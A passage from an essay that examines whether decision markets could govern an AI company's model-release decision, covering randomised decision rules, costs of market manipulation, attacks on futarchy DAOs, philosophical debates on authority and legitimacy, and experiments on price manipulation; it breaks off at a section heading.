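Medicine separates causation from correlation by assigning treatments at random, and a market can do something similar. Dynomight's 2022 post *Prediction market does not imply causation* suggests that the decision-maker roll a 20-sided die. If it lands on 1 to 19, everyone gets their money back and the decision-maker is free to follow the prices. If it lands on 20, the bets count and the decision-maker flips a coin to choose. Since the bets count only when the choice is random, traders have to forecast what each option would cause.

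Computer scientists reached randomisation by studying a related problem, experts who lie to protect their winnings. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, describe a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a two-fifths chance. An expert agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only one third. If the expert reports both beliefs truthfully, the company chooses wind and the expert earns nothing, because the company cancels the solar forecast, the only one the expert improved. If the expert instead gives the true solar forecast but claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar and never tests the lie about wind. The expert then expects to earn 2/9 of a point under a quadratic rule for correcting the solar forecast.

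The same trick works on the release decision. An expert who discovers that release carries a 15 percent risk could push the release price up to 15 cents and the waiting price up to 10. The gap would be 5 cents, so the company would release, and the expert would be paid for accurately forecasting a risk that should have stopped the release.

Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule can make experts report honestly in a market whose operator always chooses the option that looks best. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (2011), by Chen, Kash and colleagues, extended the result by showing that experts have a strict incentive to report what they believe only if every option keeps some chance of being chosen, whatever the market predicts. The proof resembles Dynomight's. If an option has no chance of being chosen, two experts who disagree only about that option expect the same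 payment for any report, so the payments can't give both a strict incentive to report what they believe.

They also show how to pay the experts. The operator divides each payment by the probability of the option it chose. If there is a 1 percent chance that the company releases a model the market considers dangerous, payments in the release market are 100 times as large when that happens. On average the expert is paid as if both markets always settled, so there is nothing to gain from steering the decision. (The result covers experts who think about one forecast at a time. Someone who plans to trade again later may still want to mislead the others.)

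Getting honest forecasts this way is expensive. An operator that could lose $1 million in an ordinary market could lose $100 million if the less favoured option has a 1 percent chance of being chosen, and $10 billion if the chance is 1 in 10,000. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes an insurance scheme that would pass this risk to a third party.

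### Could anyone accept a random release?

For the random choice to work, the company must sometimes choose the option that the market forecasts will do worse. Chen and colleagues give the example of a project manager who occasionally has to hire the slower of two developers, and call this "simply not credible behavior."

A dangerous model is a harder case. If release carries a 25 percent risk of an incident and waiting carries 4 percent, a 1 percent chance of releasing anyway adds about a fifth of a percentage point to the overall risk. Someone who looked only at averages might accept that in exchange for honest forecasts about every future model. But if the random draw selected release, the company would have to ship a product it had just judged unsafe. Patients accept random assignment in medical trials because they have agreed to take part and their doctors do not know which treatment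 is better. Neither condition would hold here, because the patients of a hospital that lost power would not have agreed to the risk, and the market forecasts would already have shown that release was the worse option.

The company would probably back out, or a government would stop it, and traders would expect this. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) finds that traders do not need to know the exact rule as long as they trust that every option has some chance of being chosen. If they expect the company to refuse, they again have an incentive to lie, even if no one has broken a promise yet.

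In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson proposes a milder form, randomly rejecting about 5 percent of the changes that the market would have accepted. A company could live with that, because holding back a safe model only delays its release. He acknowledges that this protects only the forecast for rejecting a change, and that the forecast for adopting it may still be biased. In a release decision, the forecast for adopting is the forecast of the risk of releasing the model. So the randomness people could tolerate leaves the more important forecast unprotected, and forecasters still earn nothing for a warning that stops a release.

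Some designs avoid choosing options at random. In *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021), participants submit their forecasts at the same time without seeing anyone else's. None of them can be sure which decision will follow, so each sees every option as still possible, and under certain technical conditions they report honestly even though the decision rule involves no randomness. This design gives up the running public forecast that anyone can correct at any time, which was much of Hanson's reason for wanting a market. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes another alternative, because choosing options that forecasters expect to be worse is inefficient.

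Chen and colleagues (2014) suggest asking one expert for a recommendation instead of a forecast, and paying the expert according to how well things turn out for the decision-maker. This requires no randomness, but it replaces the crowd with a single expert, whom somebody has to choose.

### Bettors with an interest in the answer

All of this assumes, as Chen and colleagues do, that traders care only about their winnings from the market. An investor in the company, a rival or a customer waiting for the model would also care a good deal about the decision itself.

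Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, asks how to pay forecasters who have a stake in the decision. In his example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park or, if rain looks likely, in a private banquet hall whose owner is related to the town's weather forecaster. Boutilier's "compensation rule" subtracts the forecaster's private gain from the payment. If a booking at the hall is worth $500 to the forecaster, the mayor pays $500 less when the ceremony is held there. The forecaster's total reward, payment plus private gain, then follows an ordinary proper scoring rule.

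To use this for the release decision, the operator would have to offset the stake that each participant has in it. If a launch partner stands to gain $30 million from a release, the operator would have to pay the partner $30 million more after a delay than after a release. The operator would also have to know what each participant's stake is. When the decision-maker knows this only roughly, Boutilier's approach can limit how far experts will shade their forecasts but cannot make them fully honest, and the limits loosen as the uncertainty grows. An operator whose traders are anonymous would know almost nothing about their stakes. *Designing Markets for Daily Deals* (2013) describes a mechanism that also gets participants to reveal their preferences about the decision, though for online advertising.

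Without compensation, the main protection is the cost of moving the price. Hanson designed an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade, which makes this cost easy to calculate. It pays by the logarithmic rule, and a number b sets how much money it takes to move the price. A trader who moves the probability from p to q receives b × ln(q/p) if the event happens and b × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it does not, where a negative amount is a loss. If the trader believes that p was correct, the expected loss is

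b × [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))].

The expression in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, written KL(p‖q), a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

Suppose b is $1 million, the true risk from release is 20 percent, and a launch partner pushes the price down to 5 cents. The table shows what the partner could win or lose, and the position of a trader who then pushes the price back up. The figures for both apply only if the company releases the model.

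| | Incident (20% chance) | No incident (80% chance) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner moves price from 20 to 5 cents | −$1,386,000 | +$172,000 | −$140,000 |
| Opponent moves price from 5 to 20 cents | +$1,386,000 | −$172,000 | +$140,000 |

If the launch is worth $30 million to the partner, $140,000 is less than half a percent of that. Four times out of five, the partner also profits on the bet and looks like a good forecaster. If the attempt fails and the company waits, the operator refunds the money, so the partner can lose money on the bet only if it gets the release. Even a small chance of success would make the attempt worthwhile.

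The operator could raise b, but for this one push to cost $30 million on average, b would have to be about $215 million. A market maker that opened at 50 percent could then lose up to $149 million on a single question. Dynomight's die makes manipulation cheaper unless the operator also scales up the bets. If the bets count only one time in twenty, the average cost of the push at the original b drops to $7,000, while the company can still follow the price the other nineteen times.

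### What opponents can do

Other traders make the manipulation more expensive. Each time an opponent restores the price to 20 cents, the partner has to spend another $140,000 on average to push it down again, and the opponent expects to gain the same amount. It would take about 215 rounds to use up the partner's $30 million. Defenders of markets conclude that a manipulator attracts well-informed opponents because they can profit from the manipulator's losses. Economists have tested this claim in laboratory markets.

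But opponents must first recognise the manipulation, which is hard because a fall from 20 cents to 5 could also mean that someone has seen reassuring test results. Opponents also need capital and a tolerance for losses, because a trader who is right about the 20 percent risk still loses $172,000 four times out of five and has to wait a year for the result.

The biggest limit on these opponents is the refund. An opponent who restores the price to 20 cents stops the release and gets their stake back without a profit. Someone trading only for money would do better to raise the price to just short of the level that stops the release. Only people who wanted to prevent the release for its own sake would go further, and they may have much less money than the people who want it to happen.

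### Attacks on a market that runs itself

*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, an August 2026 post on the blockchain developer forum Ethereum Research, examines this problem for a DAO that adopts a proposal if traders value its token more highly with the proposal than without it. MetaDAO, a platform for crypto projects, already runs markets of this general kind. In the post's examples, the token must trade at least 2 percent higher in the "pass" market than in the "fail" market for a proposal to be adopted. The post describes five ways a proposer can reach that threshold without benefiting the DAO.

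In one example, a proposer asks for $1 million for consulting work that the DAO does not need. Sceptics think the token would be worth 98 cents if the proposal passed and $1 if it failed. The proposer buys enough tokens in the pass market to hold the price at $1.02, overpaying by 4 cents per token. If other traders sell 10 million tokens, the proposer spends an extra $400,000 to gain $1 million, and would lose money only if they sold more than 25 million. Many holders who dislike the proposal still will not sell, because they would have to give up their tokens if it passed, and they would rather own the tokens than the cash. Letting outsiders bet against the token would help, but they would be risking their money against someone who may know more than they do.

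Another attack relies on vagueness. A proposer asks for $750,000 for a trading arrangement worth $150,000, and says that the terms must stay confidential until approval. A sceptic considers selling a million tokens at $1.02. If the deal is as bad as it looks, the sale makes $26,000. If the hidden terms turn out to be excellent, it loses $60,000. A sceptic who thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the deal is bad should expect to lose $8,400, and so does not sell. AI companies could create the same problem without intending to. Their safety tests contain details that would help attackers, so even an honest company has a good reason for secrecy, and traders cannot treat secrecy as a bad sign.

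The remaining attacks work as follows:

- The proposer promises useful work but does it only if opponents sell so heavily that propping up the price would cost more than the work.
- The proposer calls for a decision before an important detail is known, so that the pass price mostly reflects the lucky version of the plan. This exploits decision selection bias on purpose.
- The proposer threatens to harm the DAO if the proposal fails, which lowers the fail price. An AI company could do the equivalent by announcing that, if it has to wait, it will stop helping hospitals repair their software. The risk from waiting would rise and the gap would shrink.

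A commenter replied that the danger may be mostly theoretical. A DAO that pays one extortionate demand can expect more, so holders should mark the token down by much more than the amount taken. The commenter recalled a developer who asked Kleros, a crypto project, for a job at above-market pay. The job might have cost 1 or 2 percent of the project's value, but the commenter would have discounted the token by 5 to 10 percent if the request had passed. In the consulting example, if a discount of that size led holders to value the token at 92 cents instead of 98, the proposer would overpay by 10 cents a token, and sales of 10 million tokens would use up the whole $1 million.

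The post's author answered that every new proposal faces the same 2 percent hurdle, so one success does not make the next easier. A success mainly shows that the DAO was already vulnerable. Treating that as bad news about the token is decision selection bias, so a DAO that randomised to remove the bias would also weaken the deterrent. The author granted that a success might encourage more attempts, but thought it would also bring more scrutiny. Some holders would keep their tokens even at the larger discount.

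The commenter's evidence is one person's guess about their own behaviour, but it shows that the proposer's costs depend heavily on how holders view the future. Traders' expectations about the future would help less with an AI release. A token's price reflects everything that may happen to the DAO, so a bad precedent lowers it at once. An incident contract covers one kind of event in one year, so the possibility that the company might manipulate the next decision gives a trader little reason to change the contract's price.

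### The gatekeeper

The post's main remedy is human reviewers, who would reject vague proposals before trading began, insist on enforceable promises, and penalise threats. The author knows of no other defence that covers all five attacks, but admits that reviewers could let their own harmful proposals through and block other people's. In the author's words, review replaces some of the attacks on the market with "a centralisation assumption".

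For an AI release, reviewers would have to decide how much the company must disclose about its safety testing, whether a warning that competitors will release first is information or a threat, and which insiders may trade. These decisions bind people who had no part in them, and no later outcome will show whether the reviewers were right. So reviewers cannot be chosen or paid based on forecast accuracy alone, and someone must have the right to appoint them. If the company appoints them, it is supervising itself, and if a legislature or a citizens' panel does, the market depends on the kind of public authority it was supposed to replace.

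A supporter of futarchy could reply that judges and election officials also have to be appointed, and that checking whether a question is fit for trading is a much smaller power than deciding the answer. That defence is reasonable as long as reviewers reject only defective proposals, but refusing a question can also decide the outcome. If reviewers rejected a proposal to delay a launch as too vague, the launch would go ahead without any market having priced the delay.

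## Philosophy: whether better predictions give a right to decide

Better market designs might fix the problems with refunds, manipulation and even gatekeepers. But even if a market could then forecast serious AI incidents more accurately than executives, citizens' panels or voters, someone would still have to justify using its price to decide whether to release an AI system that exposes hospital patients to a risk they never agreed to.

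The difficulty comes from the difference between what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) calls theoretical and practical authority. A doctor is a theoretical authority because a diagnosis gives the patient a reason to believe something. A practical authority issues directives that give people reasons to act, as a legislature does when it sets a speed limit. A market with a good record of forecasting AI incidents would be a theoretical authority on them. Philosophers who judge institutions by their results think it might then become a practical authority too.

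### Authority as a service

In *The Problem of Authority*, Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, the service conception, is that authorities are justified by helping the people under them. People have a duty to follow an authority's directives if doing so helps them act on the reasons they already have better than they would by using their own judgement. For example, taxpayers already have reason to pay a fair share toward the common good, and a tax authority helps them do so by designing a fair and efficient system.

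Applied to the release decision, this gives an argument for the market:

1. People have a duty to follow directives that help them act better on the reasons they already have.
2. An AI company already has reason to help defenders repair software and to avoid exposing hospitals to attack.
3. The company would act on those reasons better by following a market than by trusting its executives, who have revenue to think about.
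4. The company therefore has a duty to follow the market.

Stephen Darwall objects to Raz's general principle that a client might do better by following a financial adviser's every instruction, yet it would be odd to say that the client has a duty to obey or that the adviser may demand obedience. Raz can reply that people are free not to pursue wealth, so the adviser is only making recommendations to those who do. That reply supports the case for the market's authority, because an AI company is not free to stop caring whether its product shuts down hospitals.

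Thomas Christiano offers a harder case. George opposes the Nazis but agrees to run a chemical weapons factory for them because he knows he would run it worse than anyone else they might appoint. Following their orders is the best way for him to slow production, so on Raz's test the Nazis seem to have authority over him, which is absurd. George's good reason to comply doesn't give the Nazis a right to command him. The same can be true of much more innocent arrangements. A hospital association might sensibly cooperate with a company's decision market because the alternative was a decision by executives alone, and the company might still have no right to impose either.

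The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a fix proposed by Nathan Adams, who adds the condition that an authority must be trustworthy and recognise the responsibility of directing others. A market would struggle to meet this condition, since nobody is accountable for its price, even though traders are accountable for their own bets.

Even without these objections, the argument establishes less than a supporter of markets would want. Under Raz's test, authority depends on the person and the subject, so a safety researcher who forecasts better than the market would have no duty to follow it. The conclusion also applies only to the company, because patients receive no directive from the market. They face whatever risk results when the company follows the market, and the argument does not address any objection they may have. Raz also accepts that deciding for oneself sometimes matters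 more than deciding well, as in choosing one's friends. The same may be true of deciding how much danger a community should accept.

### Legitimacy by results

Richard Arneson argues in *Defending the Purely Instrumental Account of Democratic Legitimacy* (2003) that democracy is legitimate, when it is, because over time it produces better consequences for people than any feasible alternative. His account does not depend on who helps whom to act on which reasons. If decision markets produced better consequences than democracy, the same reasoning would favour them, and the lack of an equal say would not in itself count against them.

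The standard is demanding, however, because a more accurate forecast improves consequences only when it changes a decision for the better. Suppose a panel estimates that release adds 8 percentage points of risk, while the correct market estimate is 5. Under the earlier rule, the company should release if the benefit B is greater than d × H, where d is the added risk and H is the harm. If B is 1, someone who sets H at 10 would release under either forecast, and someone who sets it at 40 would wait under either. The market's forecast changes the decision only for people who set H between 12.5 and 20. Outside that range, whoever chooses H has far more influence over the decision than whoever forecasts d.

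Arneson's opponents object that his view treats political equality as less important than other kinds of equality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) also records John Rawls and Jeremy Waldron's objection that utilitarian accounts offer no argument to the people who lose. An instrumentalist could answer that every system has losers and that a worse system has more of them. That answer is fair if someone can show which system is worse, but for AI releases nobody yet has a record of consequences to compare.

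Results may matter more than usual in some emergencies. Ross Mittiga and Fabienne Peter have asked whether undemocratic decisions can be legitimate when the threat to life is enormous, the evidence about what to do is robust and the democratic process is failing to act. The evidence about how to prevent an AI disaster is not robust enough to meet these conditions, though some people would say that advanced AI meets them. A market price would not make the evidence robust, because a price can look precise even when traders know very little.

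Jason Brennan defends epistocracy by asking who should not rule. His "antiauthority tenet" is that when some citizens are morally unreasonable, ignorant or incompetent about politics, this justifies not letting them exercise political authority over others. Bryan Caplan recounts in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* that Brennan argued in *The Ethics of Voting* that uninformed and irrational voters should choose to abstain, and later argued in an article that they should not have the vote.

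An accuracy mechanism looks well suited to screening out incompetent people, because it needs no exam or official to identify them. Hanson writes that people who know they are not experts will "shut up", and those who don't know it will eventually lose their money and then shut up too.

But Brennan's tenet can also disqualify the market, because people who know nothing about cybersecurity can still move the price with money they made elsewhere. A mechanism could satisfy the tenet only if it refused outside money and gave everyone the same starting balance. Even then, showing that voters are incompetent would disqualify them without showing that traders have a right to take their place.

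### "What makes you boss?"

In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), part of an exchange with Caplan, David Estlund argues that knowing best does not by itself give anyone a right to rule. He compares the inference from "economists know best" to "economists should have more votes" with the inference from "I'm right about what the law should be" to "I should rule." Both leave out a premise connecting knowledge to power. If that premise were that whoever is right may rule, then the only reason Catholics may not govern everyone else would be that their doctrine is false.

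People let doctors make life-and-death decisions, but a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent rather than from expertise, as Estlund (2009) points out in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*. Consent also distinguishes using decision markets in DAOs from using them for AI releases. People who buy a DAO's tokens, knowing that prices will determine its policies, have arguably consented. A patient whose hospital might lose power because of an AI release has not, and could avoid the risk only by staying out of hospitals. David Hume made a similar point about citizens who supposedly consent to a government by not emigrating, comparing them to someone carried onto a ship against their will who can escape the captain's commands only by jumping into the sea.

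Estlund doesn't require everyone's actual consent, because then a single unreasonable person could block any government. He requires that people be able to accept the justification for an arrangement from every "qualified" point of view. Mistaken views can be qualified, but crazy or vicious ones are not. In *Why Not Epistocracy* (2003), he uses this requirement against John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. The argument runs roughly as follows:

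1. People may rule others only on grounds acceptable to every qualified point of view.
2. For any group said to be wiser, someone with a qualified point of view can doubt that it would rule more wisely.
3. No group may therefore rule on the ground that it is wiser.

Estlund supports the claim about doubt with what he calls the demographic objection. He grants that education makes people better at governing, other things being equal, but educated people may also share traits that make them worse at it. If graduates are disproportionately white, rich or male, Mill could correct for that by giving extra votes only to a demographically representative sample of them. A doubter could still suspect that the sample contains more racists than the general population, which nobody could realistically test. Another might suspect that graduates share some harmful trait nobody has noticed. Estlund invents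 the example that they might be sexually frustrated and therefore govern like puritans. He thinks such suspicions are not crazy, given the history of privileged groups in power.

A decision market seems to escape this objection because nobody has to say in advance who is wise. Estlund wants such a procedure too. In Cato Unbound's *Knowing and Ruling* (2006), he says that people thinking and talking together can do better than chance without anyone first having to identify who knows more. A supporter of futarchy could say the same about trading.

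However, betting markets may sort people anyway. To explain why these markets beat polls, *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs* (Hanson, 2000) cites studies of election markets in which a minority of traders made offers for others to accept. This minority invested twice as much as other traders, made one sixth as many errors, and tended to be more highly educated. Hanson concludes that markets succeed partly because they give "rational and informed" traders disproportionate influence. That is close to Mill's proposal, except that the educated select themselves. Someone could reasonably suspect that people with money to trade on AI risk share a blind spot, perhaps because few of them depend on an underfunded hospital.

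Defenders of the market have a better answer to that suspicion than Mill did. If traders share a blind spot, anyone without it can make money from their mistake, and after enough settled bets people can check the record to see whether the traders were wrong. Estlund gives no general account of which doubts are qualified, and it is hard to see how a doubt about a group's forecasts could stay reasonable after thousands of correct ones. On his theory, a legitimate procedure must be the most accurate, or nearly so, of the generally acceptable procedures that do better than random. If people of every reasonable view came to accept a market's forecasts, his theory would favour using those forecasts over holding a vote on the probability of an incident.

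This concession covers only the forecast. Even if traders had a long record of correct probabilities, people could still reasonably doubt that they know how much risk is acceptable, because no bet has ever been settled on that question. Traders in incident contracts on advanced AI will also need years to build up even a forecasting record.

### Does the objection defeat democracy too?

Mulligan replies that Estlund's objections would rule out democracy and every other plausible form of government. If one reasonable person may suspect that graduates have a hidden bias, another may suspect that ordinary voters are so uninformed that they do worse than chance. Mulligan concludes that the framework is at fault and that Estlund needs a better definition of a reasonable objection.

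Estlund defends democracy by arguing that it needs only some tendency to get things right, even if another method would be more accurate. Fairness alone wouldn't justify elections, because flipping a coin would be just as fair and much cheaper. He compares democracy to a jury trial. Jurors sometimes convict the wrong person, yet a jailer who privately disagrees with the verdict may not open the cell. The verdict is binding because the evidence, cross-examination and deliberation give the trial a visible tendency to reach correct decisions. It is less clear whether every reasonable person must accept that elections have such a tendency, and on this point Mulligan's challenge seems to stand.

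Landa and Pevnick (2019) question another part of Estlund's case, his claim that epistocracy is worse than majority rule because it formally and permanently subjects some people to the rule of others, whereas a voter in the minority loses only one decision at a time. They reply that this might be a good defence of direct democracy, but that elected representatives also rule over those who elect them. Estlund had already admitted that he would not want to reject legislators' greater voting power. But voters can remove a representative at the next election, while they have no way to remove a trader who keeps winning or keeps depositing money.

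Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen agrees with Estlund's conclusion but doubts that his argument blocks every form of epistocracy. In *Estlund on Epistocracy* he offers a more modest reason to resist rule by experts. Different procedures may produce different sets of options, and an imperfect choice from a good set can be better than the best choice from a poor one. In a decision market, traders can tell the company whether to release its model now or wait a year. A panel that included hospital staff might ask why the company couldn't give the model to defenders first, and that option might be better than either of the two the traders priced.

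### Being seen to count equally

Christiano's own theory puts the weight on equality. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, the argument has roughly these steps:

1. People who share a society disagree about justice, and each of them is fallible and biased.
2. They must still make some decisions together, and justice requires a method that everyone can see treats them as equals.
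3. When people disagree this deeply, only democratic decision-making meets that requirement.
4. Someone who defies a democratic decision puts their own judgement above everyone else's, so the losing side has a duty to accept it.

A market with public rules is visible in the sense that everyone can read them, but everyone can also see that richer traders have more influence. An operator could come closer to Christiano's standard by giving every citizen the same number of credits, although the balances would soon diverge and people could still use the credits only to express beliefs.

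Arneson and Steven Wall ask why publicly visible equality should take priority over good results. If a less equal procedure would prevent ten hospital shutdowns, the patients might prefer it. Christiano answers that people have a fundamental interest in being able to see that their society treats them justly, especially when any claim about what is best may reflect the bias of the person making it. This explains why public equality matters a great deal, but it doesn't fully explain why equality should matter more than preventing ten shutdowns if people could agree that the procedure would prevent them.

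A decision market may be compatible with democratic authority. On the democratic view, an elected assembly has authority in its own right, while executives and courts have authority because they help carry out and limit its decisions. A legislature could give a decision market a similar role by choosing its questions, setting its limits and keeping the power to overrule or abolish it. The market would then depend on public authority instead of replacing it, as gatekeepers appointed by a legislature do.

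The comparison also depends on whom the market replaces. Letting a market make a release decision would reduce political equality if voters had made it before, but not if a company's executives had, because the public had no say to begin with. It is also unclear who should count as political equals, since a released model affects people in countries that never elected the legislature supervising it. Sofia Näsström argues that theorists must explain what makes a people legitimate before they can explain what makes a government legitimate.

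### Whether inclusive groups know more

Hélène Landemore challenges the assumption that a smaller, better-informed group would make better decisions. Drawing on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, she argues that democratic groups can outperform groups of experts because they have more diverse perspectives. Aristotle had a version of this idea. As Estlund explains it, the best student in a class would do worse on a test alone than working with the next few best, even though including them lowers the group's average ability.

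Markets also combine what different people know, but conversation can do this in ways that trading may not. Suppose a security engineer knows that attackers could use the new model to cut a hospital's power for two days, but assumes the backup generators would keep it open. A nurse knows that the generators run out of fuel after twelve hours, but has never heard of the model. Neither has a reason to buy the incident contract, so the price doesn't move. If they talked, both would realize that an attack could leave the hospital without power.

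Hanson acknowledges a related problem. When traders' information is complex compared with the number of things they can trade, experiments have found "traps" where nobody has a direct incentive to reveal what they know. Adding contracts usually helps. A separate contract on generator failures might reveal what the nurse knows, but someone would first have to think of creating it.

Defenders of epistocracy have a reply to Landemore's argument. Estlund points out that people can improve a discussion without having a vote at the end of it, so the wise could listen to everyone and then decide alone. Traders could likewise attend a public hearing and then go back to trading without giving the public a vote. But people who can only speak depend on the goodwill of those who decide, and Mill gives a reason to doubt that this arrangement would work as well in practice. As the Stanford Encyclopedia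 of Philosophy summarises him, giving more people a share of power forces decision-makers to take account of a wider range of interests. The encyclopedia's example is African Americans regaining the right to vote in the United States.

Cristina Lafont's deeper worry is that if people are included because they help find the right answer, they should defer as soon as someone else finds it more reliably. A market that consistently outperformed citizens' assemblies would then remove the case for holding them. Lafont thinks citizens are owed a justification for the decisions they live under, whether or not they supplied useful information. Peter thinks such worries are overstated and that legitimate government may sometimes require deference. Landemore's work therefore strongly challenges the assumption that markets know more than inclusive groups, but it gives little reason to keep participation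 if they do.

### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

Hanson's division of labour is meant to avoid this contest between experts and the public. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he describes democracy as a system for combining values joined to a system for combining information, and says he wants to replace the second and leave the first alone. His argument has three premises:

1. Democracies fail largely because they don't make enough use of available information.
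2. Speculative markets are the best general institutions for gathering information.
3. People can tell afterwards whether a nation is rich and happy or poor and miserable.
4. Voters should therefore choose the goals, and markets should choose the policies.

Evidence in Hanson's own paper makes the first premise debatable. He reports that only 29 percent of American adults could name their member of Congress, but he also cites research finding that public opinion as a whole is fairly stable and responds sensibly to new information. His list of beliefs that put the public at odds with experts includes the beliefs that the US government is hiding its knowledge of aliens (80 percent), that angels exist (72 percent) and that Jesus was born of a virgin (85 percent). Many religious citizens would deny that believing in the virgin birth shows poor judgement, and Estlund would probably count their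 objection as qualified.

Futarchy would also change the democratic side of government more than Hanson suggests. Voters now choose between candidates and parties, and legislators weigh competing values case by case. Under futarchy, elected representatives would have to write their values into a formula in advance, and a court or agency would have to measure the result. Voters, whose ignorance Hanson complains about, would elect the representatives who write the formula.

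Whoever defines the contract for an AI release would make many of the moral judgements before anyone trades. As defined so far, the incident contract pays nothing for a hospital shutdown of twenty hours, for poisoned drinking water or for an attack in the thirteenth month. It pays the same $1 whether an attack closes one small hospital or cuts off half a country.

The company's promise to release if the gap is no more than 6 cents is another value judgement. On a simple comparison of benefit and expected harm, a limit of 6 percentage points implies that a serious incident is about 17 times as bad as release is good (1 ÷ 0.06 ≈ 16.7), and traders have no way to challenge that figure.

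A broad national measure would avoid some of these arbitrary lines, but most AI incidents would barely change it. If tokens pay $1 for every trillion dollars of GDP, as in Buterin's bailout example, an attack that cost the economy $1 billion would lower each token's payout by a tenth of a cent. Hanson suggests adding health, happiness, inequality, leisure and the environment to GDP, and a formula could include most values that concern outcomes. But some people object to a risk because nobody asked them, and would object even if it never led to harm. A formula that scores outcomes can't capture that complaint, because it is about how the decision was made.

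Setting values first also assumes that people know their values before they hear the facts. A panel member might think at first that a 5 percent risk is tolerable, then learn that most of it falls on hospitals that can't afford new software and decide that it isn't, even though the forecast hasn't changed.

Separating forecasts from value judgements can still be useful. Governments already set numerical safety limits for many industries and leave specialists to estimate whether a particular plant meets them. This works reasonably well when harms are familiar and similar decisions come up often, because legislators can see what their limits led to and revise them. But AI releases are few, and each new model may cause harms that nobody thought to include in the definition of "acceptable risk". It is much harder to split that term into a forecast and a value judgement before people understand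 the risk than afterwards.

### Who gets left out

Markets can exclude people for knowing too little or for having too little money, and the moral case for each kind of exclusion is very different.

Someone who bets badly loses money and, with it, influence over later forecasts. Anyone who keeps a record of the forecasts can check the reason for this exclusion. But the exclusion shouldn't extend beyond forecasting, because being bad at estimating probabilities doesn't weaken a person's claim not to have their hospital shut down.

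Exclusion by wealth has no such justification, because people's savings are a poor guide to what they know. Suppose the nurse, who may be the only person in the market who has seen the generators fail, learns about the model and concludes that the chance of an incident after release is 15 percent, not 9. She has $500 to trade. In a market of Kelly bettors who hold $1 million between them and whose wealth-weighted belief is 9 percent, her participation would raise the price by three thousandths of a cent. An investor with the same belief and $100,000 would raise it by about half a cent.

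One strength of markets is that they reward people for looking for information, so a richer trader might find her and pay for what she knows. But she would have to convince the trader without revealing the secret, because once she had, the trader would no longer need her. The refund rule also gives the trader less reason to pay, because a warning that stops the release earns nothing.

Estlund rejects the claim that victims of injustice should have more power because of their special insight. Suffering might also distort a person's judgement, and reasonable people can disagree about whether the insight outweighs the distortion. His argument also rules out giving people like the nurse more influence on the grounds that those at risk understand it best. The nurse's knowledge of the generators is different, because she can show someone the maintenance log. Her patients may have no special knowledge,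 so any claim they have to be heard rests on what the decision could do to them.

In principle, patients could buy incident contracts as insurance, which would also push up the price. A patient who would suffer a loss worth $100,000 would need 100,000 contracts, at a cost of about $9,000. This would be a bad purchase even for someone who could afford it, because the price reflects the chance of an attack on any hospital or power grid, which is far higher than the chance of an attack on that patient's hospital. Children and people in places that ban such trading could not buy the contracts, so they would bear the loss without having had any influence on the price.

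The Tony Blair Institute's *A Prediction (Worth Testing)* (2022) argues the opposite, that prediction markets could help governments regain the public's trust. It cites a Cambridge report that found 58 percent of people in democracies were dissatisfied with their democratic institutions in 2020, up 10 points since 1995. The proposal follows Hanson's division of labour and would draw on expertise outside government. In one example, a school board with $10 million to spend on literacy lets traders forecast which of three programmes would work best, instead of relying on its own small team. A teacher from another district could contribute to that decision, which an ordinary board meeting would not allow. This is a real form of openness, and citizens who distrust officials might welcome a forecast that officials didn't write.

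Distrust could return if an agency judges the outcome of its own market. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the American public health agency, the CDC, advised the public not to wear masks. In another of its examples, the institute suggests that the CDC could have run a market on whether it would conclude, a year later, that recommending masks would have been the better policy. Traders would have been forecasting the agency's opinion of its own advice, so anyone who already distrusted the agency would have had little reason to trust the payout. An AI company that used its own logs to rule on whether an attack was "AI-assisted" would invite the same suspicion.

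The institute also assumes, without testing it, that better decisions would increase trust. People might come to trust a government that made fewer mistakes, but they might equally resent even a correct decision if strangers made it for profit and they had no chance to object before it took effect.

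## Controlled experiments on manipulation and on having a say

Defenders of markets say that well-informed traders will undo any attempt to manipulate the price, and researchers can test this by paying people to try. Defenders of participation say that people respond differently to a decision they had a say in, even when the decision is the same. Researchers can test this by letting some groups vote on a rule and imposing the same rule on others. Random assignment makes cause and effect easier to identify than in historical cases, but most of the experimental evidence comes from students playing for small sums.

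### Paying people to distort a price

*Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) reports its own test and summarises an early one that Hanson, Oprea and Porter ran in 2006. In the 2006 test, traders bought and sold an asset that had one of three values. The experimenters ruled out one wrong value for half the traders and the other wrong value for the rest, so no trader knew the true value, but together they had enough information to identify it. If the possible values are 0, 40 and 100, and the true one is 40, traders who know that it isn't 100 will pay no more than 40, and traders who know that it isn't 0 will accept no less, so the price should settle at 40.

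In some sessions, the experimenters also paid some traders a bonus that rose with the median price. The other traders knew which way these manipulators wanted to move the price and allowed for it, so the manipulation failed.

Oprea and colleagues added observers who could not trade but relied on the price to guess the asset's value. The asset was worth either 0 or 100, and each trader received a hint that was right two times in three. Manipulators earned more when more observers guessed a target value, which was unrelated to the true one. They tried to move the price, but the observers guessed as accurately as they had without manipulators.

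In both experiments, manipulators had two reasons to hold back. Trading losses came out of their own pay, and each did better by leaving the costly trades to the other manipulators, since a distorted price would earn all of them the bonus.

### A manipulator with a third of the money

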